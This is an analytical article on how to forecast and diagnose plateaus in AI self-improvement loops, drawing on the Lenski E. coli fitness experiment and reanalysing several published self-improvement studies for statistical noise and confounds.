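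To measure fitness, they let evolved bacteria compete with a reference strain and divide one growth rate by the other. The ancestor has a fitness of 1 relative to itself. Using data from the first 50,000 generations, an earlier paper from 2013 fitted two curves to the average fitness w after t generations:

Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The hyperbola levels off at a fitness of about 1.70, while the power law keeps rising. After many generations, each further doubling of their number raises the power law's predicted fitness by about 6.8%. Even after a million generations, that prediction is only 2.25, which is not absurd.

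The power law and the hyperbola both fitted well, but their forecasts were very different. According to The LTEE, the experiment's website, a power law fitted to the first 20,000 generations accurately predicted fitness up to generation 50,000. A hyperbola fitted to truncated data consistently predicted too little improvement. The test was retrospective, but it covered more than a doubling in the number of generations.

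Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested the published formulas on new measurements from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They used nine of the 12 populations. They excluded one because it had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the medium, which made the standard measurement unsuitable, and two because they no longer formed reliably countable colonies.

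The expected changes were small, so the team ran 42 competitions for each of the 27 samples, or 1,134 in total. Eight failed, and the team removed 13 outliers, leaving 1,113. The team used a reference strain from generation 40,000 instead of the original ancestor. Its fitness was closer to that of the samples, so the competitions could run for three days and measure small differences more precisely.

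| Generations | Hyperbola's prediction | Power law's prediction | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.79% | 2.13% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.54% | 1.74% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.33% | 3.91% | 5.1% |

Over the full interval, the average gain had a standard error of about 0.5 points. The hyperbola's prediction was eight standard errors too low, and the power law's was 2.5 too low (p = 0.035). These comparisons ignore uncertainty in the predictions, so they somewhat overstate the evidence against both curves.

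The forecast for generations 50,000 to 60,000 is the stricter test, because the original fits already included data up to generation 50,000. Over those later generations, the observed gain differed significantly from the hyperbola's prediction (p = 0.002) but not from the power law's (p = 0.08).

### Why the replicates mattered

The 1,113 competitions provided only nine independent data points for the comparison with the curves, one for each population. Lenski and colleagues calculated the error from the differences between populations. The populations play the same role here as reruns of a loop.

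Those differences were large. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, one population gained only 2.5%, slightly closer to the hyperbola's prediction than to the power law's, while another gained 7.6%. A researcher with only one population could have drawn the wrong conclusion, however many times they measured it.

Even with all nine populations, the experiment could not detect the slowdown that the power law predicts. Under the power law, the gain in the last 10,000 generations should have been 0.39 points smaller than in the previous 10,000. It was 0.29 points larger, but this did not differ significantly from the prediction. The new data therefore support continued growth much more clearly than they support the exact shape of the power law.

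Refitting the hyperbola to defend a ceiling is difficult with a record this long, because a hyperbola that matches the late data fits the early data poorly. If fitness is 1.66 at generation 40,000 and rises by 5.1% over the next 20,000 generations, the hyperbola needs a ceiling of about 2.0. It then gives a fitness of only 1.19 at generation 5,000, compared with 1.37 on the power law that fits the data well. A more flexible curve with a distant ceiling could still match both the early and late data.

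### Does the result depend on the fitness measure?

Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, examine whether a different measure of fitness would change the apparent trend. Let L be the natural logarithm of how many times over a strain multiplies during one daily growth cycle. There are two common measures:

Fitness per cycle = L(evolved) − L(ancestor)

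Fitness per generation = L(evolved)/L(ancestor) − 1

The Lenski experiment uses the per-generation measure plus 1. The two measures can give conflicting results because both strains share the same glucose. If evolved bacteria use more glucose for each new cell, the supply runs out sooner and the ancestor also grows less.

Suppose L is 5.0 for the evolved strain and 3.0 for the ancestor in one competition, and 4.4 and 2.5 in a later one. Fitness per cycle falls from 2.0 to 1.9, but fitness per generation rises from 0.67 to 0.76. Fink and Manhart give a longer hypothetical example in which fitness per cycle saturates early while fitness per generation keeps rising.

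They then reanalyzed over 900 competitions from the first 50,000 generations of the real experiment. The power law fitted better than the hyperbola under both measures, and also when they fitted the average of the populations. They conclude that the upward trend doesn't depend on which measure is used. The ranking of the populations does, since the two measures gave different rankings at almost every time point.

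The reanalysis compares fits but doesn't repeat the forecasts, so it is unclear whether the power law would predict fitness per cycle equally well. It also shows that fit alone is a weak basis for choosing between the curves. For fitness per generation, R² was 0.701 for the power law and 0.682 for the hyperbola, but their predictions for generations 40,000 to 60,000 differed by a factor of three.

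The original study reported much closer fits, with correlations of 0.986 and 0.969. Fink and Manhart found that it had fitted the curves to the separate populations but compared them with the average across populations, which is smoother. When they used the same data for both steps, the correlations fell to 0.837 and 0.826. A high R² for an average of several benchmarks can be misleading in the same way.

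### What carries over to a self-improvement loop

Like the bacteria, a self-improvement loop produces variants, keeps some and builds on those. Researchers can save every version, compare old and new versions under the same conditions, and start several runs from the same ancestor. The bacterial experiment is therefore a good model for how to test a forecast.

The success of a power law in describing bacterial fitness is a poor guide to whether a self-improvement loop will follow one. The bacteria reproduce in the same environment in which researchers measure their fitness, so selection and measurement have nearly the same target. A loop selects on a development score, which can rise while the held-out score stays flat. Bacterial fitness also has no fixed upper limit, unlike accuracy. Finally, bacterial mutations arise regardless of whether they would help, whereas a language model proposes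 changes intended to help and may get better or worse at proposing them.

A short self-improvement run also provides much less data. The power law that Lenski and colleagues tested had been fitted to 50,000 generations of evolution, measured at 41 time points. A run with six rounds can't determine the parameters nearly as well, so its forecast interval should be correspondingly wide.

Reruns can make up for some of this. For the SCOPE curves fitted to all six rounds, the predicted gain from round 7 to round 15 is 2.6 points on the logarithmic curve, 1.9 on the hyperbola and 0.7 on the exponential. If the gain averages 2.6 points across five reruns, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 90% interval would run from about 1.6 to 3.6, which excludes the exponential's prediction but not the hyperbola's. With ten reruns, it would run from 2.0 to 3.2 and narrowly exclude the hyperbola's prediction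 too. These intervals leave out the uncertainty in the fitted curves, so a real test would need more reruns or more rounds.

### How far a successful forecast reaches

A curve that passes the test over one doubling of the number of rounds may fail over the next. A loop that follows a logarithmic curve from round 7 to round 15 could still level off at round 20, perhaps because it has used up its supply of useful tasks. Researchers can claim only that the curve fitted to the first seven rounds predicted round 15 to within a stated error. To say the same about round 31, they would have to make another forecast and run the loop that far.

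If the score falls below a logarithmic prediction, the loop may be approaching a ceiling, or it may still be growing without limit but more slowly than the logarithm. In the bacterial experiment, the results were slightly above the power law's prediction. Researchers should report the size and direction of the error before fitting a new curve.

Every forecast also assumes that the process stays the same. The population that began to eat citrate had gained a new food source, so a curve fitted to its growth on glucose no longer applied. In a self-improvement loop, a new base model, a new tool, a larger set of tasks or a repaired evaluator could have a similar effect. After such a change, researchers need to collect data from new rounds and fit the curves again.

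This rule can become an excuse for ignoring bad predictions, so the published forecast should list the changes that would cancel it. The list should cover only changes that people make to the loop from outside. If the loop rewrites its own prompts or finds a better way to search, the result should still count, because such changes are part of the process the curve was supposed to predict. In the bacterial experiment, three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the ancestor's, and Lenski and colleagues kept them in the test.

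## Reading published plateaus and finding their cause

Researchers have reported plateaus in self-improvement runs of three, five, six and 50 rounds. Some of these look doubtful when we examine the individual benchmarks, and others are compatible with slow growth. Even when a curve really is flat, we can't tell why from the scores alone. Changing one part of the loop at a time is a better way to find the cause.

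### EvoCoT: a plateau after two rounds

*EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) retrains language models on mathematics problems they failed in all eight attempts. In each round, the model receives a problem and its answer and writes reasoning that connects the two. The loop keeps this reasoning only if the model can use it to reach the right answer. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning, first with the full reasoning as a hint, then with one step fewer at a time until the model has to solve the problem unaided.

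For Qwen2.5-7B, which had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning, the average score on six benchmarks was 51.2 at the start and 52.2, 53.5 and 52.9 after the three rounds. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning ability eventually plateaus. Splitting the average by benchmark gives a different picture:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six benchmarks | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
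| Problems solved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, out of 70 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 27 |
| Average of the other four benchmarks | 61.2 | 60.6 | 60.2 | 61.4 |

The rise and fall come entirely from two mathematics competitions with 30 and 40 problems. Each benchmark counts equally, so a single AIME problem moves the overall average by almost 0.6 points, about as much as the decline in round 3. If the model answered each problem once, as the whole-number counts suggest, the two competitions give the average a standard error of nearly 1.8 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a gain is about as large, so neither the rise of 2.3 points nor the fall of 0.6 is distinguishable from noise.

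So these scores can't show that the loop plateaued, or even that it improved the model on outside benchmarks. The loop did help on the training problems, where the share solved rose from 84.6% to 89.1%.

The result for Llama3.1-8B is clearer. Its average went from 19.5 to 20.2, then 20.4, then 19.3, and its score on GSM8K, a set of about 1,320 school mathematics problems, dropped from 80.5% to 73.3% in the last round. That drop is about six standard errors, which is good evidence that this run got worse rather than levelling off.

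The paper's main results also use the round 2 scores for all three models it ran for three rounds, and round 2 had the highest average each time. Using the highest-scoring round favors lucky scores, so some decline in round 3 was to be expected.

### HSIR: shrinking gains and an upper bound

Zhong and colleagues propose HSIR, a method that adds two steps to the medical loop described in the first section. It finds failed solutions that mentioned the right answer along the way, cuts them off at that point and asks the model to answer again. It also discards correct solutions with too much repetitive reasoning.

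Zhong and colleagues ran HSIR for five rounds on MedQA, a medical exam, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They compared it with ReST-EM, the standard loop that samples ten solutions per question, and STaR, which samples one. HSIR kept improving, but by less each round, while the other two rose and then fell. They take HSIR's shrinking gains as a sign that self-improvement training has an upper bound, and suggest that the simpler loops overfitted to easy examples.

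The paper plots all five rounds but gives exact scores only for the first three:

| MedQA accuracy, % | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 38.10 | 35.98 | 37.78 | 38.49 |
| ReST-EM | 38.10 | 41.63 | 42.81 | 45.48 |
| HSIR with fine-tuning | 38.10 | 45.33 | 46.50 | 46.58 |
| HSIR with preference learning | 38.10 | 48.31 | 49.10 | 50.90 |

The test has 1,273 questions, so HSIR's gain of 0.08 points in round 3 amounts to one question. The standard error of a gain is about 1.4 points by Wang's rule, and each row appears to come from a single run. Two larger models gained more in round 3 than in round 2 (1.26 points versus 0.62, and 0.87 versus 0.55). These differences are also within the noise, but they don't suggest a ceiling.

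The initial model's score is also a poor starting point for a curve. That model had trained on 1,000 examples, while HSIR trained on about 33,600 in round 1, 36,600 in round 2 and 38,800 in round 3, averaged over models and tasks. Much of the first gain may come from this one-time increase of more than 30-fold in training data. A curve fitted from the initial score would treat that gain as part of the loop's normal growth, and so exaggerate how much the loop slowed afterwards. I would fit the curve from the round 1 score onward and report the first gain separately.

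The last row of the table is the best evidence that 46.6% was not this model's limit on this exam. Preference learning trains the model on pairs of right and wrong solutions, and continues from the latest version instead of retraining the original. After three rounds, it was 4.3 points ahead of fine-tuning. The 46.6% score might be close to the limit of fine-tuning on these particular solutions.

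Accumulated damage to the weights can't directly explain the declines of STaR and ReST-EM, because both loops retrain the original model each round. Damage could still accumulate through the solutions that each version writes to train the next. To test the overfitting explanation, researchers could balance easy and hard questions in the training set and see whether the declines disappear.

### Chain-of-Experience: 50 rounds

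In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt the same problem repeatedly while it sees its earlier attempts and any feedback on them. The model's weights stay fixed and it carries nothing over to the next problem, so the loop improves answers rather than the system itself. Its length still makes it a useful test case.

Tu and colleagues extended runs with GPT-5 mini, o4-mini and o3-mini from 20 rounds to 50. On average, most of the improvement came in the first 20 rounds, and they conclude that learning saturates after that.

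Logarithmic growth would also produce most of its gains early. In the first 20 rounds, 1 + t goes from 1 to 21, which is 4.4 doublings. In the next 30 rounds, it goes only from 21 to 51, which is 1.3 doublings. For AIME 2025, a gain of 16.7 points by round 20 gives b = 16.7/ln 21 = 5.5, which predicts a further gain of 5.5 × ln(51/21) = 4.9 points by round 50.

| | Gain by round 20 | Measured gain, rounds 20 to 50 | Logarithmic prediction |
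|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| OmniMath | 21.2 | 3.5 | 6.2 |

The measured gains are roughly half the predicted ones, which is some evidence that growth was slower than logarithmic, but the tests are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so three models give 90 results, and a gain of 2.2 points is two more correct answers. If a tenth of the results changed between rounds 20 and 50, the standard error of the gain would be at least 3.3 points, which is larger than the 2.7-point shortfall.

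OmniMath is more informative because Tu and colleagues sampled 200 of its problems. The same assumption gives a standard error of at least 1.3 points, so the shortfall on OmniMath is up to two standard errors. The true standard errors are probably larger because all three models answered the same problems. Averaging several runs, as the paper does in its main experiments, would reduce them, but it is unclear whether Tu and colleagues repeated the longer runs.

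Growing more slowly than a logarithm doesn't imply a ceiling either. A rising power law with p = 0.135, which never levels off, and a hyperbola with a ceiling 20.7 points above the start both reproduce the two AIME gains exactly. Between rounds 50 and 125, the power law would add 2.5 points and the hyperbola about 1.

Tu and colleagues' practical conclusion, that shorter loops are enough for most reasoning tasks, is easier to defend. Someone who needs a gain of at least 5 points to justify another 30 rounds would have reason to stop at round 20 on either benchmark, although the AIME result is too noisy to rule out a gain of that size.

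### Different causes, same curve

Suppose a loop gains 4 points, then 2, then 1 in three rounds. If it accepted eight changes in every round, the changes were becoming less useful. If it accepted eight, then four, then two, the changes stayed just as useful but became harder to find. The score curve is the same in both cases, so only the number of accepted changes can distinguish them.

Good and Desai (2015), in *The Impact of Macroscopic Epistasis on Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, found a similar problem in the *E. coli* experiment. Fitness gains might slow because each helpful mutation adds less in a fitter bacterium, or because the most helpful mutations get used up. A slowing fitness curve alone did little to distinguish between competing models, including some with no interactions between mutations. When they also used the number of mutations accumulated over time, they could rule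 out many of the models.

For a self-improvement loop, the equivalent records are the number of accepted changes, the amount of data that passes the filter, and the number of tasks solved for the first time. These are very easy to save and can distinguish between explanations that fit the scores equally well.

### Two theories that predict a ceiling

The solver-verifier model of Sun and colleagues starts from the idea that a language model is often better at checking solutions than at writing them. Self-improvement works by closing this gap. Let s be the model's ability to solve problems, v its ability to check solutions and g = v − s the gap between them. In a simple linear version, both abilities improve in proportion to the gap:

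ds/dt = αg

dv/dt = βg

If α is larger than β, solving catches up with checking. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives dg/dt = −(α − β)g, so the gap shrinks exponentially from its starting value g0:

g(t) = g0 exp(−(α − β)t)

Substituting this into the first equation and adding up the gains gives

s(t) = s0 + [αg0/(α − β)] × [1 − exp(−(α − β)t)].

This is the saturating exponential from the first section, with A = αg0/(α − β) and k = α − β. If the gap starts at 10 points, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the solver eventually gains 12.5 points. If checking never improves, β is zero and the solver gains 10 points, ending at the checker's level. The ceiling depends on the assumption that checking improves more slowly than solving. If both improve at the same rate, the gap stays constant and the score rises in a straight line.

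A close fit to the solver's scores shows that the run looks exponential, but not that the gap caused the slowdown, because many other processes also use up a fixed fraction of what remains each round. The fit also can't recover the model's three unknowns, α, β and g0, because the score curve determines only A and k. This is the structural non-identifiability described earlier, and more rounds won't remove it.

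Measuring the checker's accuracy in every round would be a stronger test. The gap between checking and solving should shrink at the same rate k as the solver's distance from its ceiling. A better checker should also raise the ceiling.

In the task-centric theory introduced in the first section, the limit comes from the data instead. A better model produces more training data, which improves the model further, but this feedback weakens as the pass rate approaches 100% because a fixed number of attempts caps the number of solutions.

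As a toy example, suppose a model's error rate after each round is 0.2/√p, where p is the share of its previous attempts that passed the filter. If the model starts at 30% accuracy, the next four rounds bring it to 63%, 75%, 77% and 77%. With four times as many attempts per round, the 0.2 becomes 0.1 and accuracy levels off at 89%. The sampling budget sets the ceiling in this example, so sampling more attempts per round raises it.

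The same example shows why task order can matter. A model that starts below about 4% never improves, because too few solutions pass for it to learn from. Training on easier tasks first could lift it above that threshold. On a mix of tasks, progress might therefore flatten after the model has learned the easy ones, then speed up again once it starts solving the hard ones. A fitted exponential would miss this second rise.

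The theory guarantees a level of performance under stated assumptions, and the actual score may keep improving after that guarantee stops improving. Controlled experiments can test whether the proposed feedback occurs and whether an easy-to-hard order helps, but they can't show that a particular published run flattened for the reason the theory proposes.

### Changing one part of the loop

To test an explanation for a plateau, researchers can take the version saved at the start of the flat stretch and continue it in two branches, changing only one part in the second. Both branches should get the same number of rounds and the same compute.

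| Suspected limit | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Rescore the saved versions on harder or broader questions | Scores rise during the rounds that looked flat |
| Data pool | Replace some old tasks with unseen ones, keeping the amount of training fixed | The branch with new tasks improves more |
| Checker | Use known answers or a more accurate judge during the loop | Fewer wrong solutions pass, and the held-out score rises |
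| Exploration | Allow more attempts, or give hints on unsolved tasks | The model solves some tasks for the first time, and the held-out score rises |
| Update rule | Train on the same accepted solutions in a different way | The held-out score rises without any new solutions |

The test is the easiest to change because it only requires rescoring saved versions. The other changes require several new rounds, because a single jump followed by another flat stretch is not renewed growth.

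These comparisons need reruns too. If the gain in each branch has a standard deviation of 1 point across reruns, the averages of two branches with four reruns each have to differ by about 1.7 points to be significant at the 5% level. Testing all five changes without adjusting for the number of tests would give up to a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

If changing one part has no effect, that part may still be limiting progress. For example, new tasks won't help if the checker rejects every correct solution to them. Improving the checker also won't help if the model never finds a correct solution. When several single changes fail, it is worth trying two together.

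### Flat on one test, moving on another

Zhong and colleagues' results illustrate why the test should come first. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using IRPO, an earlier preference-learning loop. Its GSM8K accuracy was almost flat over three rounds, at 91.43%, 91.95% and 91.87%. On MedQA, which was not part of the training, accuracy fell from 52.63% to 48.39% and then 41.32%. The loop was still changing the model a great deal, but GSM8K could not show this because the model already answered most of its questions correctly.

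A model trained on MedQA with HSIR and preference learning kept improving on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It scored 28.79%, 31.70% and 34.60%, gaining about 2.9 points in each of the last two rounds. Anyone claiming that a loop has stopped improving the model should therefore say on which tasks.

### RemoteZero: adding data

*RemoteZero* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct attempt here to explain a plateau by changing the data. Its model receives an overhead image and a request, such as finding a place to resettle earthquake victims, and draws a box around a suitable area. The loop then crops the image around the box. The reward is the previous round's model's confidence that the crop fits the request, minus a penalty for very large boxes, so people don't have to mark the correct locations.

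Accuracy rose from 63.19% after round 1 to 71.29% after round 6 on the test set, and from 61.70% to 69.96% on the validation set. The sixth round added only 0.52 points on the test set and 0.18 on the validation set, and Yao and colleagues conclude that the loop was approaching saturation.

A logarithmic curve with the same total gain between rounds 1 and 6 would have added 1.0 point in round 6. The measured gains are lower, but even a test with 2,000 questions would have a standard error of about 1 point. These gains are therefore compatible with either a plateau or slow growth.

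Yao and colleagues then simulated a growing data pool by doubling the number of training queries for each new version of the model. Both the model's accuracy and the verifier's score kept improving, and the gains were still substantial in the later versions. They infer that the earlier plateau came mainly from the limited data rather than from an inherent limit of self-improvement.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't say whether the growing pool, which came from the same dataset as the original fixed pool, ever became larger than that pool. If it only reached the original size, the experiment would show that small pools limit improvement, but not that more data can restart improvement after a plateau. Larger pools may also have meant more training, since the paper's standard setup goes through the data ten times.

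A stronger experiment would start from the round 6 model and continue it in two branches with equal training. One would use the original queries, and the other would include queries the model had never seen. If only the second branch improved over several rounds, that would be much better evidence of a data limit. SCOPE already provides a similar comparison for early rounds, in which freezing its task writer sharply reduced the gains.

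Steady gains from doubling the data would still be logarithmic growth, so the limit might return as a problem of cost.

### Eight hundred tasks without lasting gains

More experience does not always help. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep their model weights fixed and store lessons in a memory, in a written set of skills, or in the instructions and procedures around the model. The agents learned only from failed attempts, without the right answers or any official feedback.

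In the longest runs, each agent worked through 800 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, after the model had already failed each task three times. The agents could sometimes solve a task after learning from their failure on it, but they did not keep improving on held-out tasks. One combination of model and method plateaued, and another got worse.

The agents attempted each of the 134 held-out test tasks once at every checkpoint. When an agent solves around half of them, the standard error of a gain is about 4 points, and the 90% interval extends 7 points on either side. A slow gain of 3 or 4 points over the 800 tasks could easily go unnoticed. The study is better evidence against large gains than for a true plateau, although similar results across several models and methods make its conclusion more convincing.

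This finding is also consistent with *RemoteZero*, whose loop retrained its model and could learn from successful answers, while these agents kept the same model and learned only from failures. Together, the two studies suggest that the amount of experience matters less than whether the loop can learn something transferable from it.

Zhao and colleagues tested several explanations for the lack of transfer. They first had people remove incorrect lessons from the agents' stored experience. This modestly improved performance on the original tasks in all five combinations, but in four of them the held-out score stayed at or below the score with no experience. Incorrect lessons were therefore only part of the problem, since many correct ones were too closely tied to the task that produced them.

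Held-out performance improved much more when agents learned from successful attempts than when they received official feedback on their failures. However, the agents that learned from successes worked on tasks that the model had already solved three times in a row, so the two groups differed in their tasks as well as their lessons. A cleaner test would give both groups the same difficult tasks and show one group a successful demonstration of each.

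SkillOpt, one method in the study, shows why it is worth checking the logs before running any experiment. It accepts a new set of skills only if they improve a validation score. In some of its online shopping runs, no proposal passed, so the agent never changed. A flat score in such a run can't show whether the agent would benefit from more experience. The proposals may have been bad, or the validation test may have been too small to detect good ones.

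### Checkers, exploration and update rules

Tu and colleagues provide evidence that better feedback can raise a plateau. On the OmniMath problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's best score was 50.5% (round 9) when it judged its own answers and 74.5% (round 17) when it was told after each attempt whether its answer was correct. On AIME 2025, the corresponding best scores were 60.0% (round 6) and 70.0% (round 13), a difference of only three problems.

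Some of this improvement may come from eliminating wrong answers rather than from better reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, a model told that its first choice is wrong can try another. The average best score across models on this test was 99.52% with correctness feedback and 81.03% with self-feedback. In a loop that retrains the model, researchers can avoid this problem by using the better checker only during training and testing the model without feedback.

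Liu and colleagues suggest that exploration limits EvoCoT. The model could not write valid reasoning for some problems even when it had the answer. Sometimes it rejected the answer, and sometimes it attached the answer to reasoning that led to a different one. They also found that the dataset had wrong answers for more than 30 problems, about 10% of those the model never solved. These cases suggest two simple experiments that the paper doesn't report: correcting the wrong answers, and adding valid reasoning from a stronger model for the remaining problems.

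More exploration may help little if the loop can't make use of the results. Zhao and colleagues let agents return to a failed task for 5, 10 or 20 extra turns to work out what had gone wrong. This improved held-out performance over learning from the original failure alone, but the differences between 5, 10 and 20 turns were modest.

In the medical loop, the standard method discarded failed attempts that were often close to usable solutions. Zhong and colleagues looked at questions with no correct solution in ten attempts and found that for nearly 70% of them, at least one failed attempt had mentioned the right answer. Some of these mentions may have been guesses, since each question has only four options. Still, recovering these attempts raised accuracy after one round from 41.63% to 44.46%, without the other part of HSIR.

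The update rule is worth testing separately for the same reason. HSIR scored higher with preference learning, and SOAR improved when its model was retrained after search had plateaued. Both results suggest that a loop can stop improving with one way of using its attempts but still improve with another. Neither comparison fully isolates the update rule. Preference learning also used the incorrect solutions and produced different data for later rounds, so a clean test would train two copies of the same saved model on one fixed set of attempts.
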